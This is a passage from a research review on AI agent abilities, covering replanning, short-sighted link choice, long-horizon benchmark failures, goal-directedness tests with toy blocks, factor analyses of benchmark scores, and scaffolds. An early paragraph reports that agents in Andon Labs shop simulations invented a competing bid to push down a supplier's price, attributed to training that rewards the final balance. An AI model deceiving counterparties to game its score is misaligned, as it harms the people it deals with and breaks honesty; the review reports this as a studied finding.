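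The discount codes are a problem for this view, because the shopkeeper recognised that the discounts made no sense and announced the right remedy, but then failed to stick to it. Most of the models that inherited a drifted portfolio likewise identified the right goal but kept the wrong stocks. Both were failures of persistence rather than judgement. A loop can keep an agent working, but it cannot ensure that the work still serves the goal, and an order to keep going might only have reinforced the bad pattern. Drift under ordinary pressure disappeared with clearer prompts and newer models, which do much more than a loop to keep an agent on its goal. Even so, most of the models that Menon and colleagues tested still struggled to recover from a bad record.

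People often acquire discernment by analysing cases slowly until they have enough experience to judge them at a glance. A scaffold can imitate the slow analysis with forced checks, though these require more calls to the model. The checks work best against mistakes that developers have already seen, and hardly anyone would have thought to include one for onion contracts. Training on results could teach broader judgement, but only about what the score measures. Andon Labs attributes the deception in its simulations to training environments that reward such behaviour. If the final balance is the only measure, an invented bid that lowers a supplier's price counts as a success.

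## Planning, and replanning when a plan fails

On Monday the shop agent promises 60 cans of chocolate milk for an office party at four o'clock on Friday. The owner allows it to spend $120. One guest is allergic to nuts. The agent orders from a supplier that charges $100 and delivers in two days. By Wednesday morning the supplier has not replied.

The agent has already shown that it can plan, meaning it can choose a series of actions based on where they lead. Now it has to replan, which means noticing that the plan no longer fits the situation and repairing or replacing it.

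### The steps of replanning

Replanning takes at least five steps, and the agent can fail at each of them:

- Predict an outcome. When the agent places the order, it should expect a confirmation by Tuesday noon. Without that expectation, an empty inbox on Wednesday tells it nothing.
- Notice the mismatch. The agent has to compare what it expected with what happened. If it marked the job as done when it sent the order, it will never look.
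- Find the cause. Suppose the supplier rejected the order because the shop's bank card had expired. An agent that blames a slow website will send the same order again with the same card. An agent that assumes the milk is out of stock will try another supplier, and the card will fail there too.
- Decide whether to repair or abandon the plan. If the owner can provide a working card within the hour, the supplier can still deliver on Friday morning. If the new card takes until Thursday, the delivery will miss the party, and the agent should ask the owner to buy the milk at a local supermarket.
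- Carry the remaining constraints into the new plan. The supermarket has 60 cans of another brand for $115, but that brand contains hazelnut. An agent that remembers the deadline and the budget but forgets the allergy has found a plan that looks fine and could put a guest in hospital.

A tester who checks only whether suitable milk arrived on Friday would record the same failure in all five cases. Some of the cases involve abilities covered earlier, since an agent needs a sense of time to notice that a confirmation is overdue and some form of memory to keep track of an allergy. Predicting outcomes, tracing causes and choosing between repair and replacement are more specific to planning.

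### How short-sighted choices compound

An agent's choices are hard to study in a real shop because a good plan can fail through bad luck. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a task that didn't involve luck. Their agents answered questions by following links in a knowledge graph, a database in which each link joins two things, such as a film and its director. Each question came with a part of the graph that contained at least one route to the answer. The agent could see which links were available, and a link always led to the same place.

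The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next link:

- Single step scores each available link and follows the best one.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far.
- Lookahead simulates two steps from each available link and chooses the link with the best total.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 routes of up to three steps and has a language model compare whole routes. It uses those judgements to choose one link, follows it, and then plans again from the new position.

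They also identified traps at the first step. A trap is a link that scores well but leads away from the answer or onto a much longer route, even though another available link would have led to the answer. The table gives averages over three sets of questions. In the table, an error means leaving every shortest or otherwise optimal route, and recovery means reaching the answer anyway.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
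|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Step-by-step agents therefore went wrong almost at once and recovered about one time in 18. The first choice caused most of the failures. Single step, beam search and lookahead performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all three failed every time when the researchers forced a first step into a trap. The recoveries in the table therefore presumably followed milder errors. In some positions no route to the answer remained, so even a perfect planner could not have recovered in every case.

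In five of six comparisons, the small model Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o working step by step. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question on average. Single-step agents mostly failed because of short-sighted early choices, whereas FLARE's remaining failures more often involved looping or stopping too soon.

Most of these questions need only one to four links, so they are long tasks only compared with answering in one step. The agent could also simulate a link without penalty and know exactly what would result. A coding agent can do something similar by trying a change on a copy of the program, running the tests and discarding the change if they fail, but a shop agent can't test an order on a copy of its supplier.

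### Does step-by-step choice have to be short-sighted?

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that the weakness is structural and support this with a proof. Suppose the shop agent ranks suppliers by price alone. One charges $90 and the other $100, but only the more expensive one can deliver by Friday. The agent picks the cheaper supplier and loses the sale. The proof shows that whenever a scoring rule prefers one action to another, there is a possible situation in which the preferred action earns nothing and the other earns an arbitrarily large reward. An agent that looks one step further ahead chooses correctly in that situation.

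Any fixed amount of lookahead can fail in the same way if the important consequences come later still. For a task of H steps, an agent that looks k steps ahead, and a largest possible reward R for any single step, there are situations in which the agent falls short of the best result by at least

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 21 steps, an agent that looks two steps ahead can lose 6R, and one that looks four steps ahead can still lose 4R.

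The proof covers only scores that ignore later consequences, but some scores reflect them. A chess master's first impression of a move already draws on thousands of finished games, and an agent that could perfectly estimate each action's eventual result could take the best-scoring action every time. Whether a language model chooses short-sightedly therefore depends on what training has taught it about consequences. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 and models of the GPT-4o generation. They did not use models trained to reason at length before acting, which can work through a plan's consequences in text.

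The paper's own results from ALFWorld, a simulated household with text commands, support this. An agent that chose step by step completed 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8%. A model that was trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting completed 77.4% without FLARE's search. On a test of 200 tasks, the gap between the last two is less than one task. Training practically matched online search here, although the paper presents search as the more dependable mechanism. Developers can apparently build foresight into either the scaffold or the weights.

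### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

HORIZON, a benchmark from April 2026, tests agents on web browsing, command-line work, database queries and robot manipulation. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks. Of the 3,132 runs, 36.3% succeeded.

They measured a task's length by the fewest useful actions needed to complete it. Buying a pair of headphones under $200 might have a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. They then lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent cannot skip, such as making a file read-only and checking this before making another file writable. Breadth extension joins separate tasks into one, whose length is the sum of the parts plus any extra actions for switching and checking. Two eight-action purchases with two checks between them would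 make an 18-action task.

The researchers started with web and shell tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed every time in a trial run, then extended them. Success fell as the tasks got longer, usually with a sharp drop at some point. The drop came after very few extensions for web agents and later for shell and database agents. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and finally 7.4% on longer ones. But the robot agent had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so these tasks tested planning without any chance to replan.

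To classify the 1,995 failures, the researchers used a language model as a judge. It read the record of each failed run and chose the main cause from seven types:

- Environment: something changes or goes wrong outside the agent, or the agent fails to notice a change.
- Instruction: the task is unclear, or the agent misunderstands part of it.
- Planning error: the agent breaks the goal into the wrong steps or picks the wrong action for a step.
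- Accumulated error: an early mistake spreads through later steps.
- Memory limitation: information no longer fits in the context or fails to come back from storage.
- Forgetting: the agent ignores an earlier constraint, even though it may still be in the context.
- False assumption: the agent relies on something it has not checked.

On 40 runs, agreement between two human experts was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the judge and one of the experts was 0.84. Both figures are respectable, but 40 runs is a small sample for seven types, some of which are rare.

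Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. By field, their share ranged from 36.7% in shell tasks to 94.9% in robot tasks. Combining the figures for the two models gives an overall share of 57%, but combining those for the four fields gives 51%, so the breakdowns are slightly inconsistent. Planning was the most common cause of failure under either total.

Wang, Bai and colleagues report that subplanning errors (breaking the goal into the wrong steps) and forgetting become the dominant failures as tasks grow. Their numbers give this limited support. The published breakdowns sort failures by field and by model, not by task length, so they do not show the shift. They also give no separate share for subplanning errors, because the judge put these in the same category as wrong single actions. Forgetting accounts for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures, since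 memory limitation, forgetting and false assumption together account for 20.8% and memory limitation alone for 18.3%. The same subtraction gives at most 4.4% for Claude. However, the main text puts the three types together at 27.5% of all failures, while the breakdowns by model imply about 15%.

Accumulated error is rarer still, appearing only in shell tasks, at 0.1% of failures, although the paper treats compounding mistakes as central to why long tasks fail. The labeling method probably explains much of this. The judge had to name one primary cause, according to the project page for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, and a mistake that spreads always begins as some other kind of mistake. The same rule hides failures to replan. If an agent makes a poor choice at step three and then ignores 20 signs of trouble, the judge may record only one planning error.

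The paper's sample records show these missed recoveries more clearly than its totals, though the researchers constructed some of the records from known patterns. One shell agent saved a list of files to disk, saw nothing on the screen and concluded that there were no files. The command prints nothing when it works, so the agent had predicted the wrong outcome. A web agent reached an error page, suspected that the server was down, and requested the same address twice more. Another shell agent expected seven lines in a file, found eight and opened the file to see why, but then abandoned the problem and counted the files in an unrelated folder.

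### Would a better model be enough?

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix these failures, and that agents need better methods for planning, checking and memory. One of their reasons is that the gap between the two models narrowed on the longest tasks. But the gap has to be small when both models fail nearly every time. A comparison of two models from 2025, one of them the smaller version of GPT-5, also can't show what happens as models improve. Switching models may even nearly eliminate one type of failure, since memory limitation caused 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's.

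Other work supports the claim better. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. Larger models did this correctly for many more turns. But models became more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, and greater size alone did not reduce this effect. This is a particular problem for replanning, because an agent that needs a new plan usually has many errors in its context. *UltraHorizon* reports that agents built on leading models scored far below people on exploration tasks that took from 60 to more than 400 tool calls, and that "simple scaling fails" on these tasks.

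Models also improve in ways other than size. Sinha and colleagues also found that recent models that reason before they answer can carry out long tasks in a single turn. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents trained on shorter puzzles and web navigation tasks could often handle longer ones with no extra training. Training was also more stable when developers split the goal into subgoals or let one action stand for several steps. If these results hold more widely, developers can improve planning over long tasks without running month-long training attempts.

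Results from models released later in 2026 are mixed. Agents now finish software tasks that take skilled people many hours, which they could hardly do without recovering from some of their own errors. But Kimi K3 improved little at the text games with hidden rules unless it kept records, and Claude Opus 5 finished fewer than a quarter of the chains of professional assignments.

HORIZON's claim therefore holds up well for anything that must last between sessions, because a model with fixed weights cannot retain a failed plan that nobody recorded. It looks weaker for planning within a session, where reasoning and reinforcement learning seem to have helped a great deal. These later results can't settle the question, because they measure whole tasks and most involve a scaffold as well as a model. A direct test would run HORIZON's tasks on newer models in the original scaffolds and count how many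 first errors each model repaired.

### One ability or two?

Planning and replanning overlap, because an agent that can predict where its actions lead can use those predictions both to choose a first plan and to recover from a mistake. In the knowledge-graph experiments, agents with lookahead fell into fewer traps than step-by-step agents and recovered about four times as often. FLARE plans again after every step, so it has no separate procedure for replanning.

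Beam search was an exception to this pattern. It initially chose traps more often than the single-step method (71.9% against 55.6%) but recovered about twice as often (11.4% against 5.4%), probably because it kept several routes open. An agent can therefore get better at recovering without getting better at planning, at least when a scaffold keeps alternatives available.

The two models in HORIZON also differ in a way that suggests separate abilities. Counting all runs, successful or not, planning errors ended about 43% of GPT-5-mini's runs and 28% of Claude's. Environment failures, which include not noticing that something has changed, ended about 20% of Claude's runs and at most 10% of GPT-5-mini's. Claude seems to have planned better but coped worse with surprises. The difference could also arise because the models attempted different mixes of tasks, or because an agent that plans well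 gets further into a task and so has more chances to meet a surprise.

A model can also notice that a plan has gone wrong and still not fully correct it. In the stock-trading tests, most of the models that inherited a drifted portfolio identified the right goal but kept stocks that did not fit it.

Replanning is best understood as planning plus the ability to notice that a prediction has failed and the ability to abandon a plan already under way. Developers can support the noticing with a scaffold that makes the agent write down what it expects and compare this with what happens. The ability to abandon a plan is harder to add from outside, because the agent still has to judge, for example, whether to phone a supplier who is late to confirm or switch to another one.

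## Do abilities that work alone still work together?

The shop agent might compare ten suppliers if its only job were to find the cheapest chocolate milk, but take the first reasonable price and move on to the delivery date if it had to supply a whole office party. A separate test of price comparison would then overstate what the agent does at work, and a forecaster who relied on such tests would expect too much of the whole agent.

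### A test with toy blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this kind of loss. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that uses everything it has can therefore score higher than a strong model that uses half. In simplified notation:

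goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result on a whole task, and "random" is the average result of acting at random. "Predicted" is the result the model would get if it did every part of the task as well as it does that part alone.

Suppose the task is to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's scores on the separate parts of the task predict 18 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5, so it achieved half of the improvement over chance that its abilities should allow. A value of 1 means the model fully used those abilities, and a negative value means it did worse than chance. A value above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

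The experiments took place in a simple text world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Models were told in the prompt that several readings would give a better estimate. Averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so for an 8 cm block the error falls from 0.8 cm with one reading to 0.2 cm with 16.

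There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Find the best arrangement and build it | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
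| Combined | Do all of this with blocks of unknown height | All five |

In the building tasks, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

To predict a model's result on the tower of two blocks, the researchers first recorded its errors when it only had to estimate one height. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added similar errors to the true heights, picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest, and recorded their true combined height. They predicted results on the other tasks the same way, but with more abilities.

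Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic; GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google DeepMind. They ran each model on every task and every part with 30 random seeds, which determine the chance events in a run.

### What the models left unused

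Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, even with so few blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and on the combined task, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

The clearest loss was in measuring. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers. Two of its readings differed by only 0.12 cm, although a single reading of a block that size is typically off by about 1 cm.

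The models' written reasoning shows that they nearly always knew they had to measure before building, so the shortfall was not simply a failure to see how the parts fit together. The longer context does not fully explain it either. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same parts one at a time without clearing the context, the models generally did better than when they organised the task themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, since it did worse in a long context on some versions of the tasks. Shallice and Burgess's patients similarly could do each small job but not organise several of them.

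Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still built a chosen arrangement about as well within the larger plan-and-execute task as they did when building was their only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models on the larger one. Comparing the models on building alone would therefore have misled a buyer choosing one for the larger task.

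The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on all four tasks, which suggests that it is a fairly stable property of a model. The order was also similar in a test where a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. Goal-directedness had little relation to how well the models did the tasks. If this holds more widely, using abilities is partly separate from having them, and it belongs on the list of what an agent needs.

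### Is it a missing ability or a different goal?

Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at information gathering when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer did not matter. Even with the encouraging prompt, it scored well below what its separate scores predicted. Training may partly explain this. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their output short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

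Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal can always be specified more finely. In their example, a mouse looking for cheese in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its movements may fit all three. They accept that separating willingness from capability could, in theory, avoid some problems of earlier measures, but the separation does not settle which goal to measure against. By the same reasoning, a model that measures each block once may be using its abilities poorly if its goal is to build the highest tower, or well if its goal is to build a fairly high tower quickly.

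This objection makes little difference to a shop owner, who loses money when an agent that could have compared ten suppliers compares only one, whatever the reason. It matters more for the remedy. A more precise instruction may be enough if the agent has misjudged how much care the owner wants, but if training has made it hasty, developers may have to train it on whole tasks that reward care. Such training can probably work, since reinforcement learning made a small agent check its payment requests far more often in the bill-splitting task described earlier.

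The eight models tested are now old, and the experiment left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Current agents use tools for hours at a time, so they probably no longer have this problem, but nobody seems to have repeated the tests on them. Arghal and colleagues followed up on the same question in 2026, but they used one small model and a different task, so their study is not a replication. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of fields. How much ability today's agents leave unused is therefore unknown, and the 2025 results mainly show that such a loss can occur and how to measure it.

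### How to look for a common factor

Everitt and colleagues compared how a single model performs when its abilities are tested separately and together. Many more studies compare different models to see whether those that are good at one ability are usually good at the others, as we would expect if agency were a single skill.

The usual tool is principal component analysis. It starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per test, and finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis, a closely related method, is used to explain only the variation that tests share, setting aside the variation specific to each test.

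In the simplest case, there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r. The first component's share of the variation is then

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With twelve unrelated tests, the first component explains one twelfth of the variance, or about 8%. If every pair of tests has a moderate correlation of 0.5, it explains 54%, and at a correlation of 0.8 it explains 82%. A large first component therefore shows that the tests are correlated, but not why.

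### What the benchmark scores show

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), an early study of this kind, covered 77 models with public weights from 21 families. The tests included general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

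None of those tests involved an agent, but Ruan and colleagues could use such scores to predict how well models would do on two sets of agent tasks, and they correctly predicted GPT-4's result from weaker models. Programming ability contributed most to the predictions. In 2024, models that programmed well and had broad knowledge apparently also made good agents. However, agents then could finish only short tasks, so the result is weak evidence about work that lasts for days.

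Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a later analysis published after Gemini 3's release in late 2025, included many agent tests. The first component gave every test a positive weight but captured only about half of the variation in scores. The second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise, gave high weights to office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics.

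The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness" and attributed it to Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic had worked on agents that write code, but that work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is modest evidence that developers can improve agents without improving everything else as much.

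Larger agent tests in 2026 did not produce a clear agent factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leaderboard had complete results on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting). Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or jobs that require tools, such as serving a bank's customers. The first component captured 79.4% of the variation. Under a rule Zhu fixed in advance, the four work benchmarks did not form their own factor. They separated from the others only when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, which the rule did not support.

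He also tried to predict each of the four from the other eleven benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation in the scores he had held back, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain was statistically reliable with the methods that fitted best, but it reversed with decision-tree methods, which fitted worse. Three factors also did better for most of the other benchmarks, so the gain was not specific to agents. The scores thus contain more than one dimension, but the extra dimensions do not correspond neatly to agency.

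*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Its scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so it is not fully independent support for Zhu's finding.

Part of the common factor in these studies is progress over time. If a table includes models released several years apart, the newer ones are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations between tests, including some with METR's time horizons, even where current models differ. Similarly, taller children in a primary school know more words because older children are both taller and better read, but height does little to predict vocabulary among children of the same age.

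Researchers have tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's results with those expected from its release date or size. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did so for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size on 19 reasoning tasks.

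| Analysis | Adjusted for | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of shared variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The common factor shrank in each case but did not disappear. Zhu's drop of about 15 points is very uncertain, because his 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

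Krakauer also reports that the common factor has weakened. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length appeared. The later group has only four models, and he calls the result provisional.

The number of factors can depend on how researchers prepare the scores. In Kearns's first analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In his preferred analysis, which adjusts for model size and stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36%. He attributes the original dominant factor to model size. But stretching the scale without adjusting for size gave almost the same split, so the change of scale seems to explain most of the difference between the two analyses. In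 Zhu's data, however, a similar change of scale made the first factor larger.

### Why a common factor does not mean a single skill

Krakauer borrows a distinction from research on human intelligence. A general factor may be only a statistical summary of correlated scores, or it may be a real capacity that causes them. The statistics are the same in both cases. Even without a single capacity, language models' scores could be correlated because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and because developers know the benchmarks and work to improve on them.

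Computing power and money can have the same effect. Suppose that twelve abilities are completely separate, but that a developer with a larger budget spends more on all of them. Let B be the variation in each score that comes from the budget and S the variation peculiar to that ability. The correlation between any two abilities is then

B / (B + S)

If B is 4 and S is 1, the correlation is 0.8, and the first component captures 82% of the variation, slightly more than Zhu found. A figure this large can therefore arise without any common skill, though this doesn't prove that budgets explain Zhu's result.

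Adjusting for release date does not show whether a common factor reflects general skill or spending. Two models released in the same month may have very different budgets, so a factor that remains after the adjustment could still reflect spending. The adjustment can also remove too much, because some of the improvement over time may come from a real general skill. Kearns adjusted for model size, but size is only one part of what developers pay for, and they no longer publish it for most leading models.

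A factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. If all 96 configurations scored zero on a test of keeping promises for a month, the scores would not vary, so the test would contribute nothing to any component. This is a serious limitation for a forecaster who wants to know which abilities are still missing. Krakauer notes that a test also becomes useless for this kind of analysis once nearly every model gets nearly everything right.

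The benchmarks also measure performance on tasks, not the component abilities of agency. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks isolates a sense of time, a stable identity or replanning. When researchers have tested such abilities directly, such as recognising one's own messages or finishing on time, they have sometimes found little connection with general performance.

Changing one ability and watching the others gives better evidence of whether abilities are separate than comparing scores does. For example, the edits that changed which messages a model claimed as its own hardly affected its arithmetic, as one would expect if the two abilities were separate. An equivalent experiment for planning would be to train a model to notice failed plans and then check whether it also planned better from the start.

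The Epoch Capabilities Index, which many forecasters use, cannot answer the question either, because it assumes a single scale. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty. Epoch AI justifies this by pointing to the median correlation between benchmarks, which is 0.73 across 17 of them. The correlation is 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. A single number therefore summarizes a model's standing reasonably well, whatever causes the correlations.

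### Two explanations with different forecasts

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would look much the same in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

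Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. It finds somewhat stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on training tasks for particular industries, since they would hardly need these tasks if improvement in one field carried over fully to the rest. But it also points out that developers may be spending the money even though the training does carry over. One possible test is whether a benchmark unlike anything in the training data still correlates with the others. Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks qualify.

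In either world, many abilities may become good enough at about the same time, which affects how a forecaster should combine the dates predicted for each. If spending becomes uneven, an ability that nobody works on still improves along with the rest in the deep world. In the contingent world, an ability such as keeping track of promises for several weeks could fall far behind while the average score keeps rising, because few customers ask for it and no popular benchmark measures it.

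## How the abilities are joined: scaffolds, training and teams of agents

Anthropic joined abilities in its shop by adding tools and checks to the scaffold and by dividing the work among several agents. A slower option is to train one model on business decisions, so that it learns to remember, plan and check as parts of one job.

### Scaffolds: parts around one model

In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began to turn language models into simple agents. The user entered a goal, and AutoGPT prompted the model to split it into subgoals. After each attempt, AutoGPT prompted the model again to judge whether it had succeeded. Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) treated such programs as early versions of a much more capable design, which would add counterparts of other human abilities to a central language model.

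Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, compared a bare language model to a person with excellent automatic speech but no memory of past events and no executive function. In an ordinary chat, the user makes up for this by setting the goal, judging the answer and trying another prompt. A scaffold can take over all of that, and Herd expected the added abilities to strengthen one another. For example, better diagnosis of failures makes an agent's memory more useful. If an agent fails to order a hairbrush online, the scaffold can call the model again to identify which part was difficult. It can then retrieve records of orders from similar websites if the problem was the order form, or cases where the product had another name if the problem was finding the brush.

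Herd therefore expected no long delays, though he thought good versions would take more than a few weeks and that larger models might overtake the approach. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or strayed from its goal. He thought the fixes were obvious, and one was to ask the model whether its recent steps seemed repetitive. He was right that developers could build such parts quickly. But having the parts did not make the shop agent of 2025 reliable. It had a goal, tools and a notes file, and it still lost money.

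Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, started from a failure of joining. Language models planned routes between rooms that were not connected, even though they could correctly reject the same routes when someone asked about them separately. The researchers' scaffold, MAP, makes a separate call to the model for each job in planning, with its own instructions and at most three examples:

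- The task decomposer sets an intermediate goal.
- The actor proposes several possible moves.
- The monitor rejects moves that break the rules and tells the actor why.
- The predictor works out the situation that each permitted move would produce.
- The evaluator estimates how many steps would then remain.
- The orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached the goal.

On three-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles, MAP solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 did when given no examples, and it never proposed an illegal move. It also solved some four-disc puzzles, on which the other methods scored close to zero. The researchers removed individual modules and found that each one mattered.

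The gains were expensive. If MAP considers B moves at each point and looks L moves ahead, a full search covers

B + B² + … + B^L

situations. With two moves at each point, that is 6 situations for a depth of two and 14 for a depth of three. The third level added cost without significantly improving the results. On a harder set of planning problems, the search cost so much that Mondal and colleagues left it out. MAP also completes its plan before carrying out any of it. It could cope when the researchers closed a route before it planned, but it never had to recover from a surprise along the way.

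Newer scaffolds work over much longer runs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor. It helped most when the difficulty was carrying out a long task reliably, and less when success depended mainly on one ability, such as visual perception, mathematical reasoning or algorithm design. This suggests that a scaffold can organise a model's existing abilities but does much less to make up for a missing one.

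*EdgeBench* (2026) tested two scaffold additions on 12-hour tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. One made the agent write down a goal at the start and mark it complete only after checking the result. The other, known as a Ralph loop, ran the agent in up to 100 rounds of at most two hours each, within the 12 hours. Both often beat a scaffold that just kept one session going, but the gains varied by task and model.

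### Where scaffolds break

A part that works well in one scaffold can do harm in another. *AutoLab* (2026) moved four models to a scaffold called mini-swe-agent and gave them tasks that reward repeated improvement, such as making a program run faster. The scaffold was designed mainly for fixing faults in code, and the models tended to submit their work too early when using it. The researchers had to add a prompt telling them to persist.

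Adding an ability can also make the whole agent worse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in a plain loop of reasoning and action, with and without a memory scratchpad. The scratchpad improved none of them on long tasks. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral 24B's from 0.71 to 0.58. The paper counts six models as harmed, but two of them lost only 0.03, the same rounded amount as a model it counts as unaffected, so only four of the losses are clear. The paper suggests that the harmed models were good enough to use the scratchpad but not to handle the extra work it caused.

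This is consistent with the gains from memory in tests where one job prepared the agent for the next. A scratchpad takes effort to maintain and helps only if the agent later needs information it would otherwise have lost.

Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly from the papers they survey that success on long tasks depends on the whole pipeline rather than any single component. A good planner makes a bad plan if its notes are outdated, and an agent never uses its good recovery procedure if its checks miss the fault. The survey also cites evidence that dividing a task into smaller steps doesn't always help, because the guidance for a step may no longer match what the step requires.

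The connections between parts get little testing. One study in the survey examined 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications. Tools and workflows received more than 70% of the testing effort, the model-driven planning component less than 5%, and prompts less than 1%. Developers mostly test the parts that behave predictably. The claim about the whole pipeline is an interpretation of the literature rather than a measured result.

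### Training on whole tasks

A scaffold's designer decides when the agent should check its notes, retry or stop. If developers instead train the model on complete tasks with reinforcement learning, the model can learn to make these decisions from their results, and its abilities can adapt to one another. For example, a model that tends to forget allergies could learn to write them at the top of its notes because runs where it did so went better.

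*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of why this may work better than assembly. The cut is the boundary between a model and its scaffold, named after Descartes's division of mind and body. Everything that crosses it has to be turned into text or a formatted request. The model's uncertainty about a supplier, for example, reaches the scaffold only if the model puts it into words and the scaffold has a place for it. In brains, the circuits that predict, choose actions and register errors exchange signals continuously. They also developed together, whereas a language model first learns to predict text and gets tools later.

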